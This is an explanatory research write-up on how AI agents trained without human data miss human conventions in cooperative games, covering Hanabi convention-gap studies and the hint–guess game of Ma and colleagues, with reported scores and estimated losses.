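Two agents can treat all colours alike and still interpret colour hints differently. Hu and colleagues noticed that one of their other-play agents often gave colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, while people on hanab.live often take a colour hint as a signal to play the card at once. Swapping red and blue changes neither rule, but partners who follow different rules will make mistakes.

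In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked for conventions that people and agents share. They compared convention gaps, or how much less often plays fail than expected from the literal hints. The gap was 26.2 percentage points for people, 21.7 for level 5 of off-belief learning and only 1.6 for level 1. They then sorted plays by features such as the partner's last action, the hints a card had received and its position in the hand.

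People and level-5 agents had almost identical gaps, 40.9 and 40.3 points, when they played a card immediately after a colour hint had pointed to it. They differed most when a hint about one card led the player to play another. The H-group teaches one such move, the finesse, in which the player plays a card from an agreed position although no hint has pointed to it. When people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint about a different card, 70% of plays should have failed based on the literal information alone, but only 6% did. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays.

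These categories don't distinguish red hints from blue ones, so they can't rule out habits tied to one colour. But they show that rules that treat all colours alike can produce large differences between people and agents.

*The Convention Gap* analyzes games between people and three rule-based agents. Based on literal information alone, the cards people played would be expected to fail 38% to 41% of the time, depending on the agent. The actual failure rate was 34.4% with an agent that simply gave informative hints, but as low as 14.4% with agents that chose hints to prompt a particular action. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the difference also held when the researchers compared the same participants' games with different agents.

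The loss from missing conventions is hard to attribute to individual conventions. Fukushima and Puphal blocked level-5 agents from making eight kinds of play that relied on conventions. Blocking all eight together lowered their score by 1.84 points, but the losses from blocking each one alone added up to only 0.77. When only one was blocked, the agents could still use the same information in other ways.

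In Hanabi, the best-supported estimate is that an agent without human conventions loses about two points out of 25 with partners who follow them. The loss might be larger with real players, since Fukushima and Puphal found that agents trained to imitate people kept the shared conventions but lost those specific to people. If the proxy partners also lack moves like the finesse, knowing those moves can't raise an agent's score with them. Casual players may not know those moves either, so the estimate may not apply to them.

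An agent that ignores colours loses almost nothing when it plays with the proxies, but shuffling the colours would have hidden any colour preferences that people have. A direct test would be to train one network on human games with the original colours and another on the same games with shuffled colours, then compare how well they predict new games. If the first did better, people would have habits that an invariant agent can't follow.

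### Meaningful labels in the hint–guess game

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, designed a game in which labels matter much more. Each player has five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Both players see both hands, but only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of their own cards, and the guesser then picks a card from their own hand. Both score 1 if the pick matches the target's number and letter, and 0 otherwise. Random play scores about 0.28.

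The obvious way to hint at a 2B is to show a 2B. If the hinter has no exact match, a card with the same number or letter may work. Sometimes people reason by exclusion. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the hinter shows 3C. A hinter who wanted the guesser to pick 1B would have shown 1B, so 3C must mean 2A, even though the two cards share neither a number nor a letter.

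The reward depends only on the guesser's cards, so renaming the hinter's cards leaves the game unchanged. Showing a 2B could just as well mean 1C, if both players knew that convention. An agent invariant to all such renamings can't use the resemblance between a hint and a target.

If a symmetry must instead rename both hands in the same way, the resemblance between cards remains. But an agent could then choose either the most similar card or the least similar one. These two rules are incompatible, so an agent needs to know that people choose the most similar card.

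Ma and colleagues found both rules in agents trained by self-play. An ordinary network takes the cards as input and outputs a value for each action, but has no direct way to compare the action with the cards. Ma and colleagues built another network that takes the features of each possible action as input. Agents with this network fell into two groups, one that matched similar cards and one that matched dissimilar cards.

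| Agents | With themselves | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary network with other-play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Network that sees action features, all agents | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Those that match similar cards | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Those that match dissimilar cards | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Agents from different groups scored close to zero together. The average across all pairs was about 0.37, as expected if half the agents belong to each group. The network made it possible for agents to use labels but did not determine how they used them. Although the training uses no human data, a developer who wants agents from the first group has to know which rule people prefer.

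The same split appeared in a version with three cards per hand, numbered from 0 to 19. When the network could use the fact that 1 is closer to 2 than to 5, one group of agents put both hands in ascending order and matched the cards by rank. The other group reversed one of the hands. Agents scored above 0.9 within each group but only 0.52 across all pairs.

Ma and colleagues recruited ten university students to test the original game with people. Each student gave hints in 15 games, and other students and agents then guessed from the same 150 hints. Nobody learned the results between games, so players couldn't develop a private code. Students guessed right 75% of the time, agents that match similar cards 77%, and the ordinary network barely beat chance. The agents that match similar cards also chose the same card as the human guesser in 80.7% of games, compared with 40.7% for the ordinary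 network.

This test did not include other-play agents. If they scored 0.35 with people, as they do with each other, ignoring the labels would lower the score by 0.42. If they scored no better than chance, the loss would be 0.49. The best supported estimate is therefore that an agent that ignores these labels loses more than half of what it could score with people. However, the 0.35 comes from one implementation, and a better invariant policy might lose less.

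The loss from using labels with machines that ignore them may be much smaller. Suppose all the machines are other-play agents, and an agent that follows the labels scores only 0.28 with them. It then loses 0.07 with each machine and gains at least 0.42 with each person, so following the labels is better on average once people make up about 14% of partners. With machines that also match similar cards, following the labels is better at any share of people.

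In these tests, the students gave hints to the agents but never guessed from the agents' hints. The results therefore show that agents can understand people's hints, but not whether people would understand the agents' hints. Ma and colleagues also shuffled the cards so that agents couldn't use card positions, which are important when people play Hanabi.
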